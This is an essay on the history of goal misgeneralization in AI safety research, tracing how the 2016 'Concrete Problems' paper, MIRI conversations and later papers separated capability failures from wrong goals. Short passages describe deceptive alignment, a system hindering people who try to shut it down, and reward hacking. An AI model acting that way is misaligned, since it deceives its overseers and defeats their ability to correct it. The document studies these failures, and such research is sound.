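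On average, 57.9% of the bad moves would have been good on the reconstructed map. The share ranged from 88.4% on grids with few walls to 37.4% in the densest mazes. So more than half of the mistakes look like Robot A's, sensible steps based on a wrong picture of the surroundings. The others could come from poor planning, a different aim or errors in the probe. The reconstruction got at most about three-quarters of the squares right, and some bad moves will look good on a wrong map by chance. Changing the model's activity in a single layer at the places the probe read had no effect on its moves, so the reconstructed map may not be what guides them.

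Another experiment by Arghal and colleagues is closer to Robot B. They put a useless key in a maze that had no door. The prompt explained what keys and doors were for, and the model could see the whole grid. It still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its bad moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress from the games described in its training data. The effect was weak, since the model reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs in the maze without a door. But missing information is unlikely to explain the detours, because the prompt and the grid gave the model everything it needed to know.

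## Why the 2016 authors described error and not a wrong goal

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not explain why its section on distributional shift is about error. Amodei and colleagues do give two reasons for the shape of the paper as a whole. They wanted problems that researchers could start testing immediately, and where a large literature already existed, they mostly reviewed it. Any other explanation is an inference from how they classified accidents, how they thought about goals and which systems they had worked on. Two of the six had argued about a competent system with the wrong goal in 2013, so the explanation can't simply be that none of them had come across the idea.

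### An argument about smiles

On 27 October 2013, Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Holden Karnofsky met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from very advanced AI. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Steinhardt a graduate student in computer science there. Karnofsky had called the meeting because he, Amodei and Steinhardt often disagreed with MIRI's strategy. MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcript before publishing it, so the speakers may not have used exactly these words (MIRI, 2014, *MIRI Strategy Conversation with Steinhardt, Karnofsky, and Amodei*).

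In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky warns that 10,000 successful trials in simulation are a poor guide to the first trial in the real world, because the two come from different distributions. His example is an AI that can make people happy only by making them smile. Its programmers watch it produce happiness 10,000 times. Then it becomes powerful enough to produce smiles directly, so it covers everything with smiley faces, which make nobody happy.

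Steinhardt thought this AI sounded extraordinarily dysfunctional, and Amodei said it had "a very brittle model of the world". Yudkowsky objected that the AI had achieved its goals both before and after the change, and understood the difference between happiness and a smiley face perfectly well. Amodei then found it odd that the programmers would design such a brittle goal. Yudkowsky replied that the programmers hadn't known its goal and had only a record of its behavior.

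The example has most of the elements of goal misgeneralization. Smiles are a proxy for happiness, the proxy stops matching the intended goal in new conditions, and the AI remains capable. Amodei first interpreted the failure as a faulty picture of the world and then as a badly designed goal. The 2016 paper has a class of accidents for each of these, but no class for a goal that the system acquired in training without its designers' knowledge.

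Later in the conversation, Amodei conceded that a change of context might well disrupt an AI's values, especially if its designers had been careless about safety. But he thought that many potentially dangerous AIs would misunderstand the world first and fail before they could do much harm, so AIs that worked properly would tend to be safe. Yudkowsky answered that an AI must work to be safe, but that it can work without being safe. He did not fear AIs with a badly wrong picture of the world, because they would either correct it or end up "as scrap".

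### Three sources of accidents

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" classifies accidents by where in the design process the error occurred. The failure of the agent that ran past the coin does not fit neatly into any of the paper's three classes.

| Source of the accident | How the 2016 paper describes it | Does the coin-collecting agent fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Maximizing the objective does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data" | No, because an agent that maximized the reward would get the coin |
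| Correct objective, too costly to evaluate often | The system extrapolates badly from a limited number of evaluations | No, because the game worked out the reward at every step |
| Correct objective, bad learning | The system would behave correctly if it had "perfect beliefs", but its training data or model is inadequate | Partly, because the training levels were badly chosen, but the agent ignored a coin in plain view |

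The phrase "perfect beliefs" suggests a picture familiar from decision theory, in which an agent picks the action that it expects to score best on its objective:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \mathbf{E}_{b}[R(a')]$$

Here $R$ is the objective and $b$ is the agent's beliefs, which determine the probability it assigns to each outcome. A system that works like this can go wrong only if $R$ is wrong, if it has to guess at $R$, or if $b$ is wrong. These are the three classes in the table.

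But training may produce a policy whose behaviour serves a different goal, $R'$, that happened to agree with $R$ on the training data. If $R'$ replaces $R$ in the formula, the system can choose badly even when the objective is correct and its beliefs are true, like the robot that goes on washing the dog. Amodei and colleagues do not write down the original formula, so it is an inference that they thought of the system that way, but it would explain why they worried only about ignorance once the objective was correct.

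Amodei's account of the third class supports this reading. On the podcast that Conn transcribed, he compared the system to a child who has never touched a stove and doesn't know that pressing a button will light a flame. The child may be learning about the world in the right way and still get burned, or burn someone else. The danger he described is that a system might do harm while it is "not fully trained", whereas the coin-collecting agent had finished its training.

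The second class is fairly close to the later idea. In an interview with Amodei, Seth Baum summed it up as a system that has good goals but ends up doing something else. Amodei agreed, and explained that the system has only a limited ability to assess what the right goal is. It can't ask a person about every action, so it uses a proxy that is easier to measure to predict whether the person is happy. But he traced the problem to the difficulty of getting enough human attention. In the coin game, the reward was trivial to compute, and the agent still learned the wrong goal because every evaluation it received was consistent with running to the right.

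It is hard to tell how much the classification shaped the section on distributional shift. The authors may have chosen their five problems first and grouped them afterwards. If so, the three classes reflect how they already thought about accidents and didn't lead them to think that way.

### Goals that programmers write by hand

A year before the paper, Steinhardt (2015) set out his views on AI risk for other researchers in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. Paul Christiano, another of the paper's six authors, commented on a draft of the essay. Amodei and colleagues cite the essay when they introduce the idea of an accident, and they credit it and Christiano's blog with inspiring parts of their paper.

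In his essay, Steinhardt asks whether AI deserves the same care that engineers take over a bridge, and whether it deserves extra precautions. He discusses distributional shift under the first question, as a matter of "ordinary engineering". Machine learning produces fragile models, he writes, because training fits them to one particular distribution. He cites a program for picking out names in text that was 92% accurate on one dataset and 58% on another that looked much the same. He adds that researchers know very little about when a model trained in one situation will work in another.

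Steinhardt discusses wrong goals under the second question, as a problem of "extraordinary engineering". He thinks a highly capable AI might gain a great deal of power and use it to pursue too narrow a goal, because AI systems acquire knowledge much more easily than values. A system learns its model of reality flexibly from data, but programmers almost always write its goal by hand. He mentions one exception, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, but he considered the field very young.

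Steinhardt thought this difference would outlast the technology of 2015. A system with false beliefs can notice that its predictions fail, but "the world might never 'tell' an AI that it learned the 'wrong values'". Yudkowsky had made the same point to him in 2013, saying that with beliefs "reality bites back" and the healthy parts of a system can detect the faulty ones. But if a tenth of a system's values changed, he said, the other nine-tenths would give it no reason to undo the change. Steinhardt had agreed that facts about the world alone cannot determine what a system should value.

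This is close to the later concern, because it explains why a system could pursue the wrong goal indefinitely while its knowledge and skill kept improving. The essay differs from the 2022 papers on where the wrong values come from. Steinhardt expected training data about values to contain systematic errors, because people are often mistaken about their own values, sometimes act immorally, and change their values over time. The coin game had no such errors in its training signal, since the agent received a reward if and only if it reached the coin, but the agent still learned the wrong goal.

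The essay therefore discusses both a shift in conditions and a system with the wrong values, but under separate headings. The 2016 section on distributional shift continues the discussion of the first. If programmers write the goal by hand, moving a robot from a factory to an office can't change that goal, so any failure there must come from what the robot has learned about the world. This is an inference, since neither the essay nor the paper makes that argument explicitly.

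Amodei talked about goals in a similar way in 2016, when he told Conn's listeners that the objective function "really defines the goal of the system or a way of judging" whether it does what its designers want. Goal misgeneralization depends on the difference between those two descriptions, because the reward in the coin game was a good way of judging the agent but did not define its goal. Amodei also called machine-learning systems literal-minded: "If you tell them to do X, they'll do exactly X." That fairly describes a robot that knocks over a vase because nobody penalized it for doing so, but not the agent in the coin game, which did something else when its designers told it to get the coin.

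The paper's proposal for a "reward autoencoder," meant to encourage agents to behave transparently, also assumes that an agent's goal is its reward function. Amodei and colleagues suggest treating the agent's actions as a coded message about its reward function, and training the agent so that an observer can decode it. The method would have addressed the question that matters for goal misgeneralization, which is what the agent is trying to do, but they proposed it as a way to avoid side effects.

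"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does discuss objectives that are not handwritten, such as reward functions learned from human feedback or demonstrations. In 2013, its coauthor Steinhardt had also described programs that infer whether a driver prefers smooth or slippery roads by watching the driver. In these cases, though, the system learns a reward function as a separate component, which then serves as an agent's objective. The agent's own goal is not treated as something else that could turn out wrong.

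### What the authors had worked on

The section on distributional shift also reflects the authors' own research. Amodei had worked on speech recognition at Baidu before turning to safety. He told Conn's podcast that a recogniser could be almost as good as a person on clean recordings of unaccented American speakers and then do terribly with accents or noise. He saw a second case at Google, whose photo software labelled people of colour as gorillas, which he attributed partly to training data made up largely of pictures of white people. He said the software should have recognised that the image was unlike its training data and been very careful about choosing a label.

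Both are failures of classifiers, and fixing either one starts with a system that detects when its predictions are unreliable. Amodei said he had become particularly interested in reinforcement learning only in the past year, so he had worked longer with classifiers than with systems that pursue goals.

Steinhardt's research interests also fit the focus on error. His Stanford page lists three: machine learning that is provably secure against attack, contracts that hold across many input distributions, and algorithms that "know when they have insufficient resources" and lower their confidence accordingly. The second and third are also themes of the 2016 section, which cites his work with Percy Liang on estimating error without labels under an earlier title, *Unsupervised Risk Estimation with only Structural Assumptions*.

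Other parts of the paper draw on the authors' work in the same way. A footnote acknowledges that the section on scalable oversight relies heavily on an informal essay by Christiano. Amodei and colleagues do not say who wrote which section, but the citations and the remarks about what "one of the authors" had found in speech recognition make it reasonable to guess that Amodei and Steinhardt supplied most of the material on distributional shift.

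Another reason is that Amodei and colleagues, by their own account, treated their five problems differently depending on how much others had written about them. They found little earlier work on reward hacking and side effects, so they aimed to explore those problems and define them more clearly. They found a large literature on safe exploration and distributional shift, and gave much of their space to reviewing it. Most of the methods they review for distributional shift are about prediction, so that section is mostly about wrong predictions. They speculated more in the sections on wrong objectives, where they discuss agents with elaborate strategies of their own.

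### A preference for problems that researchers could test

The best-documented explanation is that Amodei and colleagues deliberately avoided speculation. They write that discussion of accidents had focused on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent system with a badly specified objective, and that this can become needlessly speculative and imprecise. They wanted problems "ready for experimentation today". In the announcement on Google's research blog, Olah described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative" and called for grounding it in real machine-learning research.

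Amodei explained the reasoning at more length on Conn's podcast. He did not rule out the extreme scenarios, and he was glad that someone was thinking about them. His disagreement with the people who worried most about them was "more tactical". He wanted what he called an empirical feedback loop, in which a researcher suspects that a system has a problem, tests it, finds one part of the problem but not another, and tries again. He hoped that work on present systems would eventually help researchers understand the longer-term issues.

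The preference for describing error predated the paper and was partly meant to engage other researchers. In MIRI's notes of a January 2014 conversation about how to do this, Steinhardt says he would point to bad outcomes from poorly engineered systems and to society's growing reliance on autonomous ones, and would present the task as avoiding "unacceptable software errors". The approach worked with at least one sceptic, Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries about AI. Amodei reported that Etzioni had praised the paper in the press, and thought those worries had put off people like him mostly because they were vague.

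When "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was written, no one had shown a trained system pursuing the wrong goal, so the idea belonged with the scenarios the paper was meant to leave aside. Yudkowsky's example had been a superintelligence that covers the world in smiley faces. Researchers could not test that, but several of the paper's authors had seen the speech recogniser's overconfidence for themselves.

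But "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not apply the rule strictly. Its discussion of reward hacking considers agents that might coerce people to get reward, and agents capable enough to "see through" a trap set to catch them. It seems to make this exception because reward hacking already had modest, real examples. Game-playing agents had found and exploited bugs, and an evolutionary algorithm meant to design a timekeeping circuit had produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. The paper has no comparable example of a system that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.

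When Amodei connected the paper to the fears of writers such as Nick Bostrom, he mentioned side effects and reward hacking in particular, then added that all five problems were relevant. Side effects and reward hacking both come from a wrong objective. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" therefore did cover the worry about a capable system that does great harm, but in a different part from its discussion of distributional shift.

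### The agents of the time

A system can fail competently in a new situation only if its abilities carry over, which is why Langosco and colleagues made varied training a condition for goal misgeneralization. The best-known reinforcement-learning agents of 2016 played Atari games, which look much the same from one attempt to the next. Procgen, which can keep generating new levels, came later. Researchers who changed an Atari game would probably have seen the agent play badly, which would have looked like another case of poor performance under distributional shift.

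Amodei and colleagues recognised part of this limitation when they called popular environments "typically not rich enough" to make agents manage their own uncertainty. That remark is about uncertainty, not goals, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

The 2013 conversation is more direct evidence that Steinhardt, at least, expected bad goals and incompetence to go together. He argued that a system which repeated whatever had worked before, with no check on its robustness, might be unsafe, and also "just wouldn't function". The world changes all the time, he reasoned, so a system that couldn't cope with change would not last long enough to become dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are also products of what worked before, and go wrong when people leave the environment they evolved in and encounter high-fructose corn syrup. Steinhardt answered that people "don't go that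 haywire".

The coin experiment supports Yudkowsky on this point. The agent was robust to new layouts and enemies but not to a new position for the coin, and it was still capable enough to reach the end of level after level.

The technology of 2016 may have been advanced enough for a test of this kind. In their section on side effects, Amodei and colleagues propose a toy world in which an agent has to move a block without hitting any vases. To stop it from memorising a route, they would give it "a different random obstacle course every episode, while keeping the goal the same". The coin game that produced the failure had a similar design. If the block's destination were always in the same corner, an agent might learn to push blocks into that corner, and researchers could have found out by moving the destination. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later produced the failure in grid mazes hardly more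 complicated than this. Agents trained with the methods of 2016 might have been too clumsy to give a clear result, but Amodei and colleagues had no reason to move the destination anyway, because they were asking whether the agent would avoid the vases.

### The case for a broad category

One can reasonably object to all these explanations that the missing distinction doesn't need explaining. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" groups problems by the point at which a designer could intervene. A designer with a correct objective and poor training data would take much the same first step for the overconfident recogniser and the agent that runs past the coin, collecting more varied data. A separate heading for wrong goals would have had no experiments under it and would have invited the vague debate that Amodei and colleagues hoped to avoid. They describe their approach as framing risk in terms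 of practical issues that are "often quite general".

Yudkowsky conceded something similar in 2013. Steinhardt asked why he considered an AI's leap to superintelligence a fundamentally different problem from the ordinary changes every system has to survive. Yudkowsky answered that the problems were similar at a sufficiently fundamental level, and that this was the only reason for hope.

The objection is a good defence of the category's name and of its first requirement, that a system should often perform well in new conditions, but a weaker defence of the rest of the section. The second requirement, the explanation in terms of "perfect beliefs" and all the proposed experiments concern systems that misjudge something. A reader would have learned to look for mistakes and overconfidence in new conditions, but would have had no particular reason to check what goal a skilful agent was pursuing.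 The authors may have chosen a broad category for good reasons and then filled it with the failures they knew best.

Two of the 2016 authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, later co-wrote a paper that divides the problems differently. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists four: withstanding hazards (robustness), identifying hazards (monitoring), steering machine-learning systems (alignment), and reducing hazards in deployment. The two requirements of 2016, to perform well under a shift and to know when performance is bad, correspond roughly to robustness and monitoring, while the question of what a system is aiming at falls under alignment. Goal misgeneralization belongs partly under robustness, because a change in conditions brings it out, and partly under alignment, because the system pursues the wrong goal.

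By 2023 Steinhardt was speaking directly about goals. His talk to other researchers, *Aligning Massive Models* (Steinhardt, 2023), focused on "intent alignment", a term he credited to Christiano that means getting a system to conform to its designer's intended goals. His 2015 essay had discussed the faults of existing systems and the dangers of future ones under separate headings, but in the talk he set out to connect them.

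## How capability and goal were separated, and what the later papers took from 2016

Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of capable systems with unintended goals to at least 2016, citing two informal texts from that year. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about what he called "optimization daemons" in March, three months before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out. Paul Christiano, a co-author of "Concrete Problems", wrote in November about an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible computer program. Yudkowsky's example of the AI that makes people smile dates back to at least 2013, when he put it to Amodei and Steinhardt.

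Langosco and colleagues read both texts as describing one particular cause of the problem, later named mesa-optimization. In mesa-optimization, a process that searches for good solutions produces something that does its own searching, for its own objective. The standard analogy is again evolution, which produced people who make their own plans. Researchers who tested agents under distributional shift were asking a different question at the time.

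### Robustness as a single problem

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced small test worlds for eight safety problems, including several from the 2016 list. In the one for distributional shift, an agent has to get past a lake of lava by a narrow bridge. It loses one point per step, earns 50 for reaching the goal square, and has at most 100 steps per episode. The agent trains on a single layout, but in the test the bridge is one square higher or lower. The researchers thought a policy could pass either by observing where the lava is and steering around it, or by staying as far from the lava as possible to leave a margin for surprises.

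Agents trained for a million steps with each of two standard algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points in the test. The agents showed two kinds of capability failure: some ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for a whole episode, which loses 100 points.

The design could hardly have revealed anything else, because the goal square stayed in the same place, so "go to that spot" and "go to the goal" still described the same behavior in the test. With only one training layout, the agents also had little chance to learn skills that would work elsewhere. If the researchers had trained them on many layouts and then moved the goal, the test would have closely resembled the later cheese maze.

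*AI Safety Gridworlds* also sorts safety problems by whether each world's reward function, which the agent receives, matches a hidden performance function, which measures what the designers want. Leike and colleagues call it a specification problem if the two differ and a robustness problem if they are the same. Goal misgeneralization in the coin-collecting agent would count as a robustness problem, because the agent's reward function was correct.

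They then suggest that specification problems should have priority, because robustness problems tend to correct themselves. An agent has an incentive to become more robust, since it would probably earn more reward, but it has no incentive to repair a faulty reward function. This is reasonable for an agent that pursues reward. But an agent that pursues the right-hand end of the level loses nothing by its own standard when it misses the coin, so it has no reason to seek correction, although its designers could correct it with more training. Steinhardt had made a similar point about wrong values in his 2015 essay.

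*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike, David Krueger and others, came closer to the idea of goal misgeneralization. It proposes learning a reward function from human feedback and then training an agent on it. It describes a "reward-result gap", the difference between the reward function the agent trains on, $R$, and the one the agent seems to be optimizing, $R'$. To find $R'$, researchers would apply perfect inverse reinforcement learning to the agent's behaviour. For the coin-collecting agent, $R'$ would be something like "get as far right as possible".

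Langosco and colleagues acknowledge the 2018 paper's term as an earlier name for the difference between the intended and the behavioural objective. However, the gap it describes includes failures of every kind, and the paper lists overly sparse rewards, poor training settings, too little exploration, distributional shift and deliberate attacks among its causes. An agent stuck against a wall in the lava world also has a gap, since its behaviour is ideal for a reward function that rewards touching walls.

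Elsewhere, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* assumes away the problem that the gap describes, saying that if people understand the reward function, "we know what the agent is optimizing for". The coin-collecting agent is a counterexample, because its reward function was easy to understand. When the paper discusses distributional shift directly, it warns that a change in what the agent observes could make the policy's output useless, which is again a capability failure.

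### Benign and malign failures

Christiano had already separated the two kinds of failure in February 2018, in an essay on how to keep AI systems from failing catastrophically in new situations. He called a failure benign if the system can't handle a situation and therefore performs badly. It may act erratically, or an attacker may be able to exploit it. He called a failure malign if the system still behaves competently but pursues an unintended goal. Benign failures can be disastrous when the stakes are high, as human incompetence can, but they don't systematically work against what people value.

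Christiano doubted that anyone could eliminate benign failures in the worst case, or needed to. He had more hope of eliminating malign ones, partly because training makes a system intelligent only by improving what it does on the training data. A part of the system that never did anything in training would therefore not be intelligent enough to cause a malign failure, so researchers who can look inside the system during training have a chance of finding any part that could.

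He admitted that the two kinds can be hard to tell apart. For example, a system might predict what a person wants, get it slightly wrong, and then search every possible strategy for the one that best satisfies its prediction. The initial mistake is a failure of competence, but it results in a powerful search for something the person doesn't want.

### Learned optimizers

The term mesa-optimization comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Scott Garrabrant. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer. Training scores the model on the base objective, but the model's own search optimizes a mesa-objective, which may differ from the base objective.

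Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that one of the paper's main distinctions is between the loss function designers train a model on and the objective the model learns to follow internally. This divides alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means getting the loss function to match what people want, and inner alignment means getting the model's own objective to match the loss function.

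Two imaginary agents in the cheese maze illustrate the definition. The first has learned habits, such as turning up or right at junctions and backing out of dead ends. The second compares several routes to the upper right corner in advance and takes the shortest. Both ignore the cheese and end up in the corner, so both have misgeneralized, but only the second is a mesa-optimizer.

Langosco and colleagues point out that mesa-optimization can also occur without goal misgeneralization. A mesa-optimizer may have the right objective but could still pursue it by unwelcome means. For example, a system built to make accurate predictions might make self-fulfilling prophecies. A mesa-optimizer might also deceive people or seek power without any distributional shift.

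The most worrying case in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* is deceptive alignment, in which a model understands the base objective but pursues it only as a means to another goal. Shah and colleagues use a similar case to argue that even a correct reward is not enough. They compare a model that does its task as intended with one that has another goal but knows people may shut it down if it misbehaves. The two behave identically in training, so they get the same training score.

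### Two axes of robustness

Mikulik set out the distinction between capability and goal in a short 2019 note, *2-D Robustness*. He had developed the idea with van Merwijk, Skalse and Hubinger while they were working on their paper, but it did not fit naturally there. He argued that because training selects a mesa-optimizer for good results on the base objective, it should behave competently and produce the desired outcomes in familiar situations. In a new situation, it can score badly either because it breaks or because it competently achieves a different objective.

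Researchers usually treat robustness as a single quantity, the difference between a system's performance in familiar and in new conditions. The 2016 requirement that a model should often perform well on $p^*$ treats it that way too. Mikulik proposed two axes instead, one for capabilities and one for alignment. Applied to the coin game, they give four cases:

| | Goal carries over | Goal does not carry over |
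|---|---|---|
| Skills carry over | Gets the coin wherever it is | Runs skilfully past the coin |
| Skills do not carry over | Heads for the coin but falls into a pit | Heads for the wrong place and falls into a pit |

When capability and goal robustness are separate axes, more robust capabilities are good only if the system's goal is also robust, whereas on a single scale more robustness is always better. Mikulik gives the example of a system capable enough to hinder people who try to shut it down. If its skills did not carry over to that situation, it would be harmless there. He concludes that people might prefer some systems to be totally confused in new situations rather than competently pursue the wrong objective.

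Some simple arithmetic shows when this is true. Suppose that a system stays competent in a new situation with probability $c$. If it does, it pursues the right goal with probability $g$, which is worth 1, and otherwise a wrong goal, which costs $h$. If it breaks, nothing happens. The expected value is then

$$c\,[\,g - (1-g)h\,]$$

A higher $c$ improves this only if the expression in brackets is positive, which requires

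$$g > \frac{h}{1+h}$$

If pursuing the wrong goal does ten times as much harm as pursuing the right one does good, $g$ has to exceed 10/11, or about 91%, for competence to have positive expected value. With $g$ at 80%, a system that always stays competent has an expected value of −1.2, while one that breaks half the time has an expected value of −0.6. In the coin game, missing the coin carries no penalty, so $h$ is zero and more competence never makes the result worse. In the game where the agent followed a bad partner, every wrong visit brought a penalty, so more competence did make the result worse.

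The conclusion depends on breakdowns being fairly harmless. A power-grid controller that breaks down can black out a city, so a more competent controller may be an improvement even if its goal is somewhat unreliable.

Mikulik conceded that there was no obvious way to measure the two axes separately, whereas the single quantity is easy to measure. In the comments, one reader suggested inferring a reward function from the system's behaviour in new conditions, then counting how many training steps a fresh system needs to do equally well on it. The more steps the fresh system needs, the more skill the original system must have kept.

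Other readers disputed whether the axes are separate. One said that a classifier shows a pure capability failure when it mislabels a doctored photograph of a panda. Another asked why this was not a failure of the objective, if the objective was to classify pandas accurately. A third thought robots that plan by searching were a clearer example, because the search may be too hard in a new setting. That reader granted that one can always describe a bad planner as a good planner with an odd goal, as Armstrong and Mindermann had shown, but argued that researchers can often tell the difference by fine-tuning or prompting the system. The reader thought it was worth trying because capability failures might disappear as systems grow, while goal failures might get worse.

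### From terminology to experiments

By 2020, people were using "inner alignment" in two senses. The narrow sense concerned the objective of a mesa-optimizer, while inner alignment in the broad sense failed whenever a system's capabilities generalized and its objective did not. Hubinger's November 2020 post *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* kept the term for the narrow sense and called the broad one "objective robustness". Inner alignment implies objective robustness, but an agent that acts from habit can have objective robustness without being a mesa-optimizer.

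A comment on *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* questioned the division, predicting that performance would rise smoothly with more computing power, data and model capacity, with no clear divide between capability robustness and objective robustness. The coin experiment is evidence that at least some trained agents can have one without the other.

The same discussion had produced proposals for experiments. On 23 September 2019, Hubinger published a post on how to investigate inner alignment empirically, and the cheese maze implements an idea from that post. Three days later, Matthew Barnett suggested the game of keys and chests in a post of his own. Hubinger later said that the maze example showed how an agent could be capable without being aligned, even if it isn't obviously running a search.

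Langosco and colleagues then carried out both ideas. Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco had independently proposed demonstrating the failure, and Lee Sharkey suggested using Procgen and thought of the coin experiment. The team met through AI Safety Camp and thanks Hubinger and Rohin Shah for guidance throughout the project. Their 2021 preprint cites the paper by Hubinger and his co-authors as its main inspiration.

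### A new name

Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey first presented the experiments in a 2021 conference presentation, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using Hubinger's term, "objective robustness failures". By the 2022 paper, the team had adopted Shah's term "goal misgeneralization", which they say avoids confusion with reward misspecification. Because "objective" often means the function that designers write, an "objective robustness failure" could sound like a reward function that, in new conditions, stops expressing what the designers want.

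They also wanted to stress the connection with out-of-distribution generalization and avoid relying on any notion of optimization. Their experiments give good reason to avoid it, since they showed what the agents did in changed levels but not that any agent was searching internally for ways to reach an objective. They say explicitly that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, though they add that under a broad enough definition, misaligned mesa-optimization might be the same thing as goal misgeneralization.

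Shah and colleagues call mesa-optimization a type of goal misgeneralization, whereas Langosco and colleagues treat the two as distinct phenomena that can occur together or separately. Both groups agree that goal misgeneralization can occur without a search inside the model.

The new name, "goal misgeneralization," also brought the idea closer to the subject of the 2016 section, because it describes a way of doing badly on new data. Hubinger and his co-authors had started from what might be going on inside a model.

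### What the later papers cite

Three of the four papers below cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mainly for problems with rewards and objectives. For distributional shift, they cite a 2009 book, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*.

| Paper | What it cites the 2016 paper for | What it cites on distributional shift |
|---|---|---|
| Leike and colleagues, 2017 | Side effects, scalable oversight, and the effort to make safety concerns technical | The 2009 book |
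| *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, 2018 | Flawed reward models and reward hacking | The 2009 book |
| Langosco and colleagues, 2022 | Reward misspecification | The 2009 book |
| Shah and colleagues, 2022 | Catastrophic risk from misalignment, and distributional shift | Section 7 of the 2016 paper |

The 2021 preprint by Langosco's team likewise cites the 2016 paper only for reward misspecification. In the 2022 version, Langosco and colleagues cite it to define reward specification, then say that goal misgeneralization is a distinct problem. They credit Hubinger's group and Mikulik as "perhaps the first" to explicitly distinguish goal failures from capability failures. Christiano's essay is more than a year older, and Mikulik had pointed to it in his note.

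Shah and colleagues are the exception. They call goal misgeneralization a subproblem of robustness. Others have described robustness problems as distributional shift, underspecification or spurious correlations, and Shah and colleagues cite Section 7 of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" for distributional shift. They also add a condition that the 2016 category lacks, which is that the behaviour must remain coherent. Robustness problems in general include random behaviour, but coherent behaviour can do more harm.

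This citation comes near the end of their paper, after the definition and the examples. In the introduction, they credit "recent work" by Hubinger's group and Langosco's with proposing that a system may pursue an unintended goal even when its specification is correct. They also cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" there, alongside books by Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, for the concern that a capable system might disempower humanity, although the 2016 paper had tried to avoid extreme scenarios.

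Other concepts in the two 2022 papers also come from outside Section 7. To describe how goals can differ, Shah and colleagues borrow three terms that a DeepMind team introduced in 2018. The ideal objective is the one designers have in mind, the design objective is the one they use to build the system, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes the system's behaviour. Goal misgeneralization is a mismatch between the design and revealed objectives. Shah and colleagues add that a system may have no single revealed objective, because the goal that fits its behaviour can change with the environment.

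Langosco and colleagues find a close parallel in Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh's 2016 work on inverse reinforcement learning, which gave two reasons why an observer may be unable to identify an agent's reward function. First, some changes to a reward function, such as doubling every reward, don't affect which policies are better. Second, the observer may not have seen the agent in a situation where two different reward functions would lead to different behaviour. Goal misgeneralization can arise for the second reason, as when the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level.

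The citation record may understate the influence of the 2016 section because the section was largely a review. Someone who wants a source for distributional shift can cite the older literature directly, including the 2009 book, which Section 7 cites. Shah and colleagues also suggest that a system could keep several functions that fit its training data and defer to people when those functions disagree. For this they cite a 2011 framework called "knows what it knows", which Section 7 also cites. They may have found it there or just as easily elsewhere.

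*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which Schulman and Steinhardt co-wrote in 2021, keeps alignment and robustness under separate headings, so it does not connect the 2016 section to goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues cite it only to explain why goal misgeneralization matters for safety.

### The people in common

Amodei and colleagues thanked David Krueger, Laurent Orseau and Victoria Krakovna for detailed feedback on the 2016 paper. Six years later, Krueger and Orseau co-wrote the paper by Langosco and colleagues, and Krakovna co-wrote the one by Shah and colleagues, who thanked Steinhardt for feedback. Orseau and Krakovna had also worked on *AI Safety Gridworlds*, and Krueger on the paper that introduced the reward-result gap. All three very probably knew the section on distributional shift, which Krakovna had summarised for the Future of Life Institute in 2016.

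But Krueger and Orseau joined the project too late to have supplied its central idea. Langosco and colleagues record that Krueger became involved after the original preprint, when he proposed the definition in terms of agents and devices. Orseau joined later, after the conference's deadline for adding authors, and ran the calculation on the grid. The method they brought comes from a 2018 paper that Orseau co-wrote, not from Section 7. Amodei and colleagues do not thank Koch, Langosco or Sharkey, who proposed and designed the project's first experiments.

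Krakovna's case is less clear, because Shah and colleagues don't say who contributed which ideas. Still, thanking someone for feedback shows only that they commented on a draft, and commenting may change the draft more than the commenter's own thinking. AI safety was also a small field, so the same names would probably recur even if the idea had come from somewhere else. Borrowed terms, credited distinctions and reused experiments are better evidence of an idea's origin, and most of these come from the discussions of 2018 to 2020.

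Christiano is the strongest personal link between the 2016 paper and the later work. He co-wrote the paper, and less than two years later he wrote an essay, which Mikulik then cited, describing failures in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal. He did not present the distinction between capability and goal as an extension of Section 7.

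## Do the 2016 remedies work against goal misgeneralization?

The remedies in Section 7 of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" could work against goal misgeneralization even though they weren't designed for it. Researchers have tried several of them on agents with the wrong goal, in some cases in the coin game. We can work out what importance weighting would do from the definitions alone.

### Reweighting

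Importance weighting relies on the covariate shift assumption, which the coin game satisfies. If the input is a picture of the whole level, the best move in that level is the same in training and in the test, because the rules and the reward haven't changed. Amodei and colleagues objected that designers can't test this assumption, but the coin game's designers can be sure it holds because they wrote the game.

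Importance weighting still fails. It gives each training level the weight $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, but $p_0(x)$ is zero for every level with the coin in the middle, so the training set contains no such level to weight. Designers can only reweight levels with the coin at the end, which doesn't favor going to the coin over running right, because both earn the same reward in all of those levels.

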